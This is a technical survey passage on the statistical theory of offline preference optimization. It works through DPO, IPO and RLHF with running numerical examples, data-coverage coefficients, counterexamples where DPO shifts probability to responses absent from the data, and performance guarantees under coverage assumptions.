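# Statistical theory of offline preference optimization and data coverage

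## How learning from a fixed set of preference pairs is modelled

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on judgements that people made before training began. The training set is a fixed list of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one an annotator preferred. Training makes the model more likely to produce text of the preferred kind. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well under it.

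A fixed data set contains no direct evidence about responses it lacks. If training moves the model towards such responses, its true quality can fall while its estimated score keeps rising, a failure known as overoptimization. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible explanations: the data may lack the necessary information, in which case no algorithm could do better, or existing algorithms may fail to use information that is there. Much of the statistical theory is an attempt to tell these cases apart within a shared mathematical model.

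### Prompts, responses and labels

A prompt x is sampled from a distribution ρ. The language model, called a policy and written π, assigns x a probability distribution over responses, and one response a is sampled from it. That response has a reward r*(x, a), a number that represents its true quality, and the episode then ends. Statisticians call this setup a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

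The whole response counts as a single action, even if it runs to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time). Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this reasonable because only the text so far changes between tokens, and the model's choice of token fully determines that change. Treating the response as one step also avoids a failure that Jiang and Xie (2025) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. In multi-step problems, a standard method of estimating long-run value can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-parameter model class that contains the right answer.

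The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so small differences compound. If training multiplies the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 1.1, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely.

The data consist of n labelled pairs. For each one, the reference policy π_ref, meaning the model before preference training, produces two independent responses a and b to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. (Where the pairs come from some other source, the definitions below need that source's distribution in place of π_ref.) The label follows the Bradley–Terry model:

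P(a preferred to b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the label is equally likely to favor either one. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance.

Theorems also assume that rewards lie in a bounded range, such as 0 to R_max. The bound matters because reward gaps of 10 and 11 both produce win rates above 99.99%, so labels can hardly distinguish them, and recovering large gaps takes enormous amounts of data. The guarantees therefore include factors such as e^(2R_max), which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

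The example used throughout has one prompt with three possible responses, to which π_ref gives probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, so the rarest response is the best. Out of 1,000 pairs sampled from π_ref, about 490 contain the same response twice and are useless, about 490 compare the first response with the second, and only about 20 compare the third with either of the others.

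### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Huang and colleagues, like most researchers in offline reinforcement learning, judge a policy π by its expected reward J(π), the average of r*(x, a) over prompts x drawn from ρ and responses a drawn from π. They aim to learn a policy π̂ with J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, where the comparison policy π* may be the best policy or just a good one.

Song and colleagues judge a policy by

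J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The reverse KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The two goals can rank policies in opposite orders. In the example with β = 0.1, always giving the third response earns the maximum expected reward of 1.0, but its KL of log 100 ≈ 4.6 lowers J_β to 0.54. Always giving the first response earns an expected reward of only 0.8 but has a higher J_β of 0.73. The policy that maximizes J_β gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12, with J_β = 0.75 and an expected reward of 0.81.

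A bound on the gap in J_β does not give the same bound on the gap in expected reward. If π̂ comes within ε of the comparison policy π* on J_β, the definition of J_β implies that its expected reward may still fall short by as much as ε + β·KL(π*‖π_ref). When the comparison policy always gives the third response, the extra term is 0.46, and more data does not reduce it. Conversely, a policy can be close to π* in expected reward and arbitrarily far below it on J_β. Giving even a tiny probability to a response outside the support of π_ref makes the KL infinite and J_β = −∞, though expected reward may barely change. The value of −∞ in Song and colleagues' counterexample to DPO therefore applies only to J_β, since expected reward always lies between 0 and R_max.

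### Fitting a reward to the labels

The usual way to learn from the labels is maximum likelihood. Given a class 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the r̂ that maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of

log σ(r(x, a₊) − r(x, a₋)),

where a₊ is the preferred response and a₋ the rejected one. Only differences enter. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to some prompt changes nothing, so the data can at best determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. RLHF then looks for a policy that maximizes the average of r̂ minus the KL penalty.

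DPO merges the two steps. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized goal has the closed form π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x, a)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the likelihood. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the policy's implicit reward. DPO is the same Bradley–Terry fit, using implicit rewards. In the example, the policy that maximizes J_β has implicit rewards of about 0.05, −0.25 and 0.25. The gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 between them exactly equal those between the true rewards, although the rewards themselves differ.

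For the fit to succeed, the class must contain the truth, an assumption called realizability. For a reward model it means that 𝓡 contains r*, up to a constant per prompt. For DPO it means that the policy class contains the maximizer of J_β. Nobody can check this directly, since r* is unknown. Granting it, write Δr(x, a, b) for r(x, a) − r(x, b), and measure the error of the fit on fresh pairs from the same source as the data:

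ε_stat² = E[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²], with a and b both drawn from π_ref.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most a constant times log(|𝓡|/δ)/n, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions (for infinite classes, a suitable measure of size replaces it). The constant grows exponentially with R_max. The proof shows that a candidate whose predicted win rates are far from the true ones has a lower log-likelihood than r*, by a margin that grows with n. The logarithm of |𝓡| appears because the proof must rule out all bad candidates at once. The exponential factor comes from converting errors in win rates into errors in reward, because σ is nearly flat at its ends.

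### How far a policy strays from the data

The guarantee above holds on average over responses from π_ref. A trained policy produces different responses, or the same ones with different probabilities. Coverage coefficients measure this mismatch, and three versions are in common use.

The simplest measure of coverage is the maximum density ratio, the largest value of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts x and responses a. It is infinite if π gives any response that π_ref never gives.

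Huang and colleagues use an average in place of the maximum, the L1 coefficient:

C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

Written as an expectation under π_ref, the coefficient C^π is the average of (π/π_ref)². The chi-squared divergence D_χ²(π‖π_ref) is defined here as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, and expanding the square gives C^π = 1 + 2D_χ². Many textbooks omit the half, which gives C^π = 1 + D_χ² instead. C^π is never larger than the maximum of π/π_ref.

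The third version assumes that the reward is linear, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a known list of numerical features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The data can then provide information about a response they don't contain, provided its features vary in directions the data have explored. The feature-covariance coefficient is the largest ratio, over all directions u in feature space, of the mean square of u·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)) when a comes from π to its mean square when a comes from π_ref, with b drawn from π_ref in both cases. This form applies to pairs. For single observations, Jiang and Xie give the analogue with φ in place of the feature differences, and note that it can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

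The table gives these for the example. The last column is for the case where a single feature, with values 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, determines the reward.

| Policy | Maximum ratio | L1 coefficient C^π | Feature-covariance coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the first response | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Always the third response | 100 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Maximizer of J_β at β = 0.1 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

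For a policy that always gives the same response, the maximum ratio and C^π both equal one over that response's probability under π_ref. They differ for the maximizer of J_β, which gives the rare response only 12% of the time. The drop from 100 to 3.0 in the last column depends on the assumption that the model is linear. Comparisons between the first two responses determine θ, and the linear model uses θ to extend the result to the third. If the model is wrong about the third response, the small coefficient does not protect against the resulting error.

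### The change-of-measure inequality

Coverage matters because of a short calculation that most of the later theorems share in some form. Let e = Δr̂ − Δr* be the error of the fitted reward on a pair. Draw a from the new policy π and keep b from π_ref. Then

E_{a∼π}|e| = E_{a∼π_ref}[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(E_{a∼π_ref}[(π/π_ref)²])·√(E_{a∼π_ref}[e²]) = √(C^π)·ε_stat.

The equality comes from reweighting the average, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. So when the policy changes, the reward error grows by a factor of at most √C^π. Jiang and Xie prove a variant for squared errors with the maximum ratio in place of C^π. Taking square roots to return to unsquared error gives a factor of the square root of that ratio.

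In the example, suppose the fitted reward r̂ has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on pairs from π_ref. The average error is then at most √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07 for the policy that always gives the first response, but it can reach 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the policy that always gives the third. Errors close to this second limit are possible. If r̂ is exact on the first two responses and wrong only on the third, an error of 0.05 on the data allows the third response's reward to be off by about 0.36. This is more than its true lead of 0.2 over the first response, so r̂ can rank it below the first.

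The error grows with the square root of C^π, and ε_stat shrinks like 1/√n, so the number of pairs n needed to hold the error at a given level is proportional to C^π. The policy that always gives the third response therefore needs 50 times as many pairs as the one that always gives the first.

Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO contains the coverage coefficient without a square root, so it appears to disagree with other papers. The difference arises because their proof replaces both responses in the pair, drawing one from the optimal policy and the other from the learned policy, so the density ratio enters twice. Keeping one response from π_ref avoids this. Nothing is lost, because subtracting J(π_ref) from both J(π*) and J(π̂) leaves their difference unchanged.

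### Which policies the data must cover

Consider a learner that simply picks the policy π̂ with the highest average fitted reward. By its own estimate π̂ is at least as good as π*, so any true shortfall must come from errors in the estimates:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C^{π*} + √C^{π̂})·ε_stat.

The term with C^{π*} seems unavoidable, since learning to match a policy requires data about what that policy does. The term with C^{π̂} is harder to handle, because π̂ depends on the data and isn't known in advance. The standard remedy is to assume a bound on C^π for every policy the learner might choose, which is called all-policy or global coverage. Single-policy coverage assumes a bound on C^{π*} alone. In the example, if all three fixed-response policies are candidates, the all-policy coefficient is 100, while the single-policy coefficient is 2 for a learner that only needs to match the first response.

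The difference is far larger for text. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which actions trace a path through a tree and each path is a separate policy. For any data distribution, some policy has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths. Language generation has the same tree structure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 responses of ten tokens, and no reference policy can give all of them appreciable probability. Restricting the policy class can lower the coefficient, since a network cannot change each response's probability independently, but theorists have to assume such restrictions explicitly.

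Pessimism makes the bound on the learned policy's shortfall depend only on uncertainty about the comparison policy π*. Let L(π) be a lower bound on J(π) that the data support for every policy at once, and choose the π̂ that maximizes L. Then J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), so the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most J(π*) − L(π*).

### Where these ideas came from

These ideas predate preference training for language models. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, studied an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function to sampled states. Most earlier analyses had tracked the worst error over all states, which ordinary regression does not control. They tracked average errors instead, building on a technique that Munos had published in 2003. This required a quantity linking the distribution of the samples to the states that policies reach later. They called it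 the concentrability of future-state distributions, and the term "concentrability coefficient" is still used. Their learner had a simulator and could sample any transition from any state, so poor coverage was a less pressing problem than it later became for fixed data sets.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explained why fixed data sets make learning difficult by splitting a learned policy's shortfall into three parts. Intrinsic uncertainty comes from limited data on the optimal policy. Optimization error is zero if the learner maximizes its estimate exactly. Spurious correlation arises because the learner uses the same data to estimate rewards and to choose among actions, so it tends to choose actions whose rewards it has overestimated. For example, if every action is worth exactly 0 but the observations are noisy, an action observed only once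 has a noisier average than actions observed many times, so it often has the highest estimate.

Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from each estimate, large where data are thin, and prove that the spurious part then disappears from the bound. The penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with its sign reversed. For models linear in known features, the bound depends on how well the data cover the feature directions the optimal policy uses, and does not require uniform coverage. They cite earlier work on pessimism, including several algorithms from 2020 that penalized poorly covered actions and theoretical work by Liu and colleagues and by Buckman and colleagues. Jin and colleagues added a general condition on the penalty and, for linear models, a proof that no method can do much better.

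*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on single-policy coverage. It defines a policy's coefficient as the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If there is only one state and the policy always takes action a, the coefficient is 1/μ(a), where μ(a) is the action's share of the data. The numbers 2 and 100 in the running example are values of this coefficient.

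### What each kind of result can establish

The same paper contains three kinds of theorem about one bandit problem, which makes it convenient for comparing how useful each kind is. In this problem, the data record rewards directly rather than preferences.

Good coverage of the best action is not enough to guarantee that choosing the action with the highest observed average reward works well. In one counterexample, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while many others give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. An inferior action that appears only once in the data, and happens to give 1, then looks perfect. Rashidinejad and colleagues use this idea to prove that choosing the highest observed average can lose almost 0.3 in expected reward, for any sample size from 500 upwards, even when the best action supplies over 90% of the data. The result doesn't show how often such cases arise,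 and it doesn't rule out other algorithms. A pessimistic rule does well on the same problem. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses "counterexample" for something stronger, a family of problems that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of data. Papers on preference optimization use the word in both senses, so it is worth checking which algorithms a given counterexample applies to.

An upper bound limits the loss of a particular algorithm on every problem that meets the assumptions. For the pessimistic rule, the loss relative to a covered action is at most 2√(C·log(2A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where A is the number of actions, N is the number of observations and C is the coefficient of the action used for comparison. With three actions, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, about 3,800 observations suffice when C = 2, and about 190,000 when C = 100. The algorithm may need far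 fewer. If one method has a worse upper bound than another, the reason may be a weaker proof.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C is at least 2, every algorithm loses at least a constant times √(C/N) on some problem in the class. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so the pessimistic rule is minimax optimal up to that factor, meaning that no other method has a substantially better worst case. The lower bound concerns the hardest problem in the class, and a smaller class can be much easier. If the best action is known to account for more than half of the data, a learner can pick the most frequent action, and its expected loss falls exponentially with N.

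Experiments include what the theorems leave out, such as real networks, imperfect optimizers and annotators who may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Song and colleagues trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize text and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Such a result can show that an effect occurs and is large enough to matter for those models, that data set and that judge. It rarely tests a theorem strictly, because nobody observes r* or knows whether the policy class is realizable. A result that contradicts a theorem's prediction therefore usually counts against the theorem's assumptions, and one that matches the prediction may have another cause.

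## Counterexamples: policies that fit the data and still fail

The DPO loss depends on a policy only through the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each labelled pair. Multiplying the probability of every labelled response by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged, and the remaining probability can go to any response outside the data. Several papers construct counterexamples this way.

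### A response the reference policy never gives

Song and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that if the reference policy π_ref gives some response zero probability, then some policy has J_β = −∞ even though its implicit reward matches the true reward to within a mean squared error of ε on responses drawn from π_ref. Preference labels cannot guarantee a match this close, because they don't determine the reward's additive constant, which affects the mean squared error. So DPO can fail even when the fit is better than labels alone could make it.

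In one counterexample, β = 1 and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first two responses have true rewards of 0.405 and 0, so the first wins 60% of comparisons between them and the policy (0.6, 0.4, 0) maximizes J_β. Multiplying the first two probabilities by e^(−0.1) gives 0.543 and 0.362, which leaves 0.095 for the third response. The implicit reward is then too low by exactly 0.1 on both covered responses, so the new policy passes the test with ε = 0.01. The log-ratio between the first two responses is still log 1.5, so both policies give a 60% win rate and an average DPO loss of 0.673 on pairs of different responses. No number of extra pairs from π_ref would distinguish the two policies.

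The −∞ comes entirely from the reverse KL term. If the third response has reward 0, expected reward falls only from 0.243 to 0.220. How much probability can move to the third response depends on the reward error relative to β, because the scaling factor in the proof is e^(−√ε/β). At β = 0.1, the same reward error of 0.1 would allow 63% of the probability to move.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, has the same weakness. It uses a squared loss that pulls the log-ratio of two responses towards a target set by their win rate p. When π_ref gives each of two responses probability one half, the minimizer satisfies

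log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = (p − 1/2)/β.

This follows from a closed form derived in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). Song and colleagues print p/β instead, but their argument works with either value. With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the first response must be 1.105 times as likely as the second, and the policies (0.525, 0.475, 0) and (0.105, 0.095, 0.8) both meet that condition. Song and colleagues conclude in their Proposition 4.2 that even an exact minimizer of IPO's loss on infinite data can have J_β = −∞. The result depends on the missing response, because Chen and colleagues prove that the minimizer is unique when the data source and the reference policy both give every response positive probability.

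### The earlier construction and its assumptions

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already given a similar example. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used for the second stage of RLHF. The reference policy is again (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the data consist of one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If a policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (1, 0, 0) both minimize it. RLHF cannot produce (0.1, 0, 0.9), because its solution multiplies π_ref by exp(r̂/β), which leaves the third response with probability zero for any finite reward.

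Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can return minimizes the DPO loss. This holds because DPO's change of variables gives the RLHF policy the same likelihood as the fitted reward. Together with the example, this shows that the RLHF solutions are a proper subset of the DPO solutions.

Song and colleagues object that this example allows an arbitrarily large reward error and assumes that one response always wins, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. Their own example has bounded rewards, noisy labels and a small error. They concede that RLHF can also fail, putting all its probability on the third response, if the learned reward of that response can grow without limit. Their separation between the two methods therefore requires a bound on the learned reward, which they justify by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

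### Infinite data from an incomplete source

An appendix to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general result for DPO with unlimited data. Let π_off, which may differ from π_ref, be the policy that supplies the responses. The loss on a pair is smallest when the predicted win rate equals the true one, so at the minimum the learned policy has the same probability ratios as the optimum π* on every pair that π_off can produce. On those responses, it equals π* times some constant. The loss does not determine the constant or how the remaining probability is divided among the other responses.

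For example, suppose π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), β = 1 and the true rewards are 0.405, 0 and 0, but the data compare only the first two responses. The optimal policy is (0.5, 0.33, 0.17), with J_β = 0.18. The policy (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) has the same ratio between the first two responses, so it has the same loss, but its J_β is −1.12. The gap in J_β is finite because π_ref gives the third response positive probability, even though the data do not include it.

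Covering the optimum is not enough for DPO when the learned policy can have a different support from π*. In the example of Proposition 4.1, the data cover every response that π* gives, and the ratio π*/π_off is at most 1.2, yet DPO can still put probability on a response that π_ref never gives. Xiong and colleagues conclude that convergence to π* requires this ratio to be finite everywhere, but they consider only learned policies with the same support as π*, which rules out this failure by assumption.

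*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to an oversimplified regularizer in the DPO loss. Restoring the complete regularizer also determines the probabilities of unobserved responses. Computing this regularizer exactly would require going through every possible response, so the paper develops an approximation.

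### When every response has positive probability

Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which is always positive, so every response has a nonzero probability and Proposition 4.1 does not literally apply to them. But it matters how small the probabilities are.

If π_ref gives the third response probability 10^−6 instead of 0, the same policy (0.543, 0.362, 0.095) has a reverse KL of only about 1.02. Its J_β is about −0.80 instead of −∞, compared with 0.22 for the optimum. However, the density ratio on the third response is about 95,000, and the coefficient C^π is about 9,000. Because KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, reducing π_ref's probability by another factor of a million would add only 1.3 to the KL. This insensitivity motivates chi-squared penalties.

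The implicit reward of the third response is too high by about 11, but the response is so rare under π_ref that the mean squared error in the accuracy test rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The response appears on average about once in a million draws, or 500,000 pairs. In a data set of 100,000 pairs, there is an 82% chance that it never appears.

Knowing that rewards lie between 0 and 1 is less useful for ruling out this policy when β is small. A reward error of 11 is implausible in that range, but the implicit reward is proportional to β. At β = 0.1, the same three probabilities imply that the third response leads the first by only 1.1, close to the maximum possible gap of 1.

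Song and colleagues give a more extreme construction in an appendix that needs no zero probabilities. The fitted reward is too high by n on one response, which has probability 1/n⁴ under π_ref, and is exact on all others. The mean squared error is therefore 1/n², which vanishes as n grows. With n = 20 and β = 1, the error is 0.0025, yet the resulting policy puts more than 99.9% of its probability on a response with probability of about six in a million under π_ref. They use this to show that the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) can also be arbitrarily large.

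In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a finite dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. They assume that π_ref gives every response positive probability and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Each pair has one label, so the winner's observed win rate is 100% even if annotators would disagree about it. The loss approaches its minimum as the probabilities of all the rejected responses go to zero, provided the preferred responses keep some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the remaining probability can go to text that never appeared in training. Increasing β slows the approach to such a policy but does not change the set of minimizers.

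Deterministic preferences are an unrealistic description of people, which is one objection to the construction by Xu and colleagues. The objection is weaker when each pair has only one label, because such a data set looks exactly the same as one with deterministic preferences.

### Whether training finds the bad policy

Each of these proofs shows that a bad minimizer exists. But training starts from π_ref and follows a particular path, which may lead to a different minimizer.

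In one example, a policy has one adjustable score, or logit, per response, and gradient descent starts from π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 10^−6). Each update raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount, leaving the third unchanged. When the first two responses reach the correct probability ratio of 1.5, the probability of the third has fallen by about 2%. Training ends almost exactly at the optimum, although the loss has infinitely many other minimizers.

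The effect on the uncovered response depends on π_ref, however. If π_ref is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the same labels favor the first response, the same change in logits raises the third response from 10% to 11.4%. The rejected response loses more probability than the preferred one gains, and the difference goes to the uncovered response. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO also raised the average probability of the absent half.

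Real networks share parameters between responses, which can either prevent probability from leaking to responses outside the data or cause it to. Song and colleagues illustrate the helpful case with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the log-ratio π/π_ref is linear in the features, its values on the first two responses determine its value on the third. With a uniform π_ref and a win rate of 60% for the first response over the second, the only solution at β = 1 is (0.47, 0.32, 0.21), so the class excludes policies that fit this win rate but put most of their probability on the third response. In a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, they trained a policy with DPO on pairs that excluded the best response. The probability of the best response rose while that of the preferred training responses fell. This shift was correct because the true reward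 was linear in the same features.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a model in which sharing parameters across responses does harm. A response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and the data contain one pair, with "very good" preferred to "very bad". Both responses contain "very", so its logit cancels in the loss, and gradient descent only raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Once each has moved by 4, the probability of "very good" has dropped from 11% to 1.8%, and that of "good good" has reached 96%. The loss keeps falling as the two logits move apart, so further training keeps lowering the probability of the preferred response. Gradient descent moves towards this degenerate solution even though every response had positive probability at the start.

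Small neural networks can behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained one on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test with a recurrent network that chose paths through a small tree. When trained on a single preference between two paths with each of DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC, the network put substantial probability on paths absent from the data.

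The DPO loss does not determine which responses gain the probability that others lose, but in language models the outcome is not arbitrary. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84 during training, from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. They attribute this to the geometry of the model's internal representations. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so the difference between their vectors can point largely away from "No" itself, and tokens aligned with that difference gain probability. The effect also appeared in a realistic task, where training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to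 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the drop. Both the original and the filtered data left most possible responses uncovered, so missing coverage alone does not explain why one run failed and the other did not.

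## Guarantees for methods that trust the fitted reward

The counterexamples all rely on responses that are absent or nearly absent from the data. When the data cover every response well enough, plain DPO has a performance guarantee, even though it does not account for errors in the fitted reward.

### DPO under all-policy coverage

Song and colleagues prove the guarantee in their Theorem 4.1. They assume that π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ C for every policy, prompt and response. They also assume that the implicit reward r̂ of the DPO policy π̂ matches r* to within a mean squared error of ε on responses from π_ref. If π* maximizes J_β, then

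J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = O(C√ε).

For the proof, let e = r* − r̂ be the reward error, and let Ĵ_β be the regularized goal with r̂ in place of r*. The shortfall splits into three parts:

[J_β(π*) − Ĵ_β(π*)] + [Ĵ_β(π*) − Ĵ_β(π̂)] + [Ĵ_β(π̂) − J_β(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero, because a DPO policy always maximizes the regularized goal for its own implicit reward. The KL terms cancel in the other two parts, which leaves

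J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E[e(x, a) − e(x, b)], with a from π* and b from π̂.

This average is at most the root mean square of the same difference. Drawing a and b from π_ref instead changes the probability of any pair by a factor of at most C², one C for each response. The mean square on pairs from π_ref is at most 2ε, so the shortfall is at most C√(2ε). The argument uses only differences in reward, so it also works with a bound on the error in those differences, which is the only error that labels can control.

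The proof needs coverage of π* because r̂ may be too low on good responses, and coverage of π̂ because r̂ may be too high on the responses that π̂ gives. The second kind of error can cause a much larger loss. In the running example with β = 0.1, suppose r̂ is exact on the first two responses and 0.5 too high on the third. The third response is rare under π_ref, so ε is only 0.0025, but π̂ gives it 95% probability and falls 0.18 short of the best J_β. The expected reward of π̂ rises because the third response is the best, but the KL penalty rises by more. If r̂ is 0.5 too low instead, ε is the same and the shortfall is only 0.013. The coefficient C^π* is 2.9 in both cases, while C^π̂ is 91 in the first and 1.8 in the second.

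The bound is loose in this example, since with C = 100 it allows a shortfall of 7.1, far more than any policy here could lose. But a tighter proof would not remove the need to control π̂. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes DPO's dependence on all-policy coverage to its lack of pessimism.

### Why coverage gets worse with length

C^π can grow exponentially with response length because small differences between π and π_ref compound from token to token. Suppose π_ref chooses between two equally likely words at every step, and π chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies C^π by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. After 100 steps the coefficient is about 50, and after 500 steps it is about 330 million. If the two policies differ at only 10 of the 500 steps, the coefficient is just 1.5. But all-policy coverage depends on the worst policy in the class. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in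 Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that if the class contains the uniform policy, the coefficient is finite only when every possible response can appear in the data, including those π* would never give.

Length alone can also cause poor coverage. A lemma in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) shows that the probability of sampling a response of length L falls exponentially with L if the chance of stopping at each step stays above some constant. When that chance is at least 1%, at most 0.7% of responses are exactly 500 tokens long, so a policy that always writes 500 tokens has a coefficient of at least 150. Real models rarely stop in the middle of a sentence, which makes the constant small and the effect weaker.

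*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) analyzes DPO using a coefficient that measures coverage one step at a time, comparing how often two policies reach a state and take a given action there. This helps avoid the multiplication when many paths lead to the same state. But in text generation the last state contains the entire response so far, so the coefficient reduces to the one for whole responses.

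### Shared features in place of missing responses

The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses density ratios only to bound the reward error under other policies in terms of the error on the data. Song and colleagues show in Example 6.1 that shared features can provide such a bound even when the density ratio is infinite.

This example uses the three-response case from the previous section, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), a uniform π_ref and comparisons between only the first two responses. The true reward weights are (1, 10), so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the best response, the third, is missing from the data. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), but its argument requires the third response to be the best.) The comparisons show that the second response's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's. In a linear model with these features, this gap is half the difference between the two weights,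 so the weights differ by 9 and the third response's reward must be 4.5 higher than the second's.

With β = 1, DPO then gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The probability of the preferred training response falls from 33% to 1%, so such a drop doesn't by itself mean that DPO has failed.

The policy that always gives the third response has an infinite density ratio relative to the data. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, its feature-covariance coefficient is only 10, in the single-response form that Song and colleagues use here. An error of δ in the estimated gap between the first two responses becomes an error of 2δ in the gap between the first and the third.

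Without shared features, the same labels lead to a very different policy. If each response has its own logit and gradient descent starts from the uniform policy, training raises the second logit by 2.25, lowers the first by 2.25 and leaves the third unchanged. The final probabilities are about 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, so the best response becomes less likely than before training.

Song and colleagues describe global coverage as necessary and sufficient for DPO, but the example shows that the bounded density ratio it requires is necessary only when the policy class is flexible enough to treat responses separately. DPO would still give the third response 99% probability if the linear model were wrong and that response were worthless.

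### What other losses aim at

Theorem 4.1 depends on DPO's link between policies and rewards, which many related methods lack. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats DPO and related methods as loss minimization. For each preference pair, let z be log(π/μ) on the preferred response minus log(π/μ) on the rejected one, where μ is a base policy that the designer chooses. Training minimizes the average of a loss ℓ(z). DPO uses ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−βz)), IPO uses (z − τ)², and both set μ = π_ref. The framework represents early stopping and extra regularizers as restrictions on the policy class.

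These methods aim at the policy π_target that minimizes the expected loss on every pair separately. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, π_target is the maximizer of J_β. The target depends on the base policy. In the running example with β = 0.1, DPO's target gives the three responses probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12, but a uniform base policy would change them to 0.12, 0.01 and 0.88.

The main theorem assumes that some policy in the class meets the target on every pair, and that errors in log-probability are at most C times larger in mean square under π_target than under the data. The loss must also have curvature of at least c around the target, and no log-probability may exceed M/4 in size. If the expected loss of π̂ is within η of the minimum, then

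KL(π_target‖π̂) ≤ √(η/c) + √(Cη/c) + ½e^M·Cη/c.

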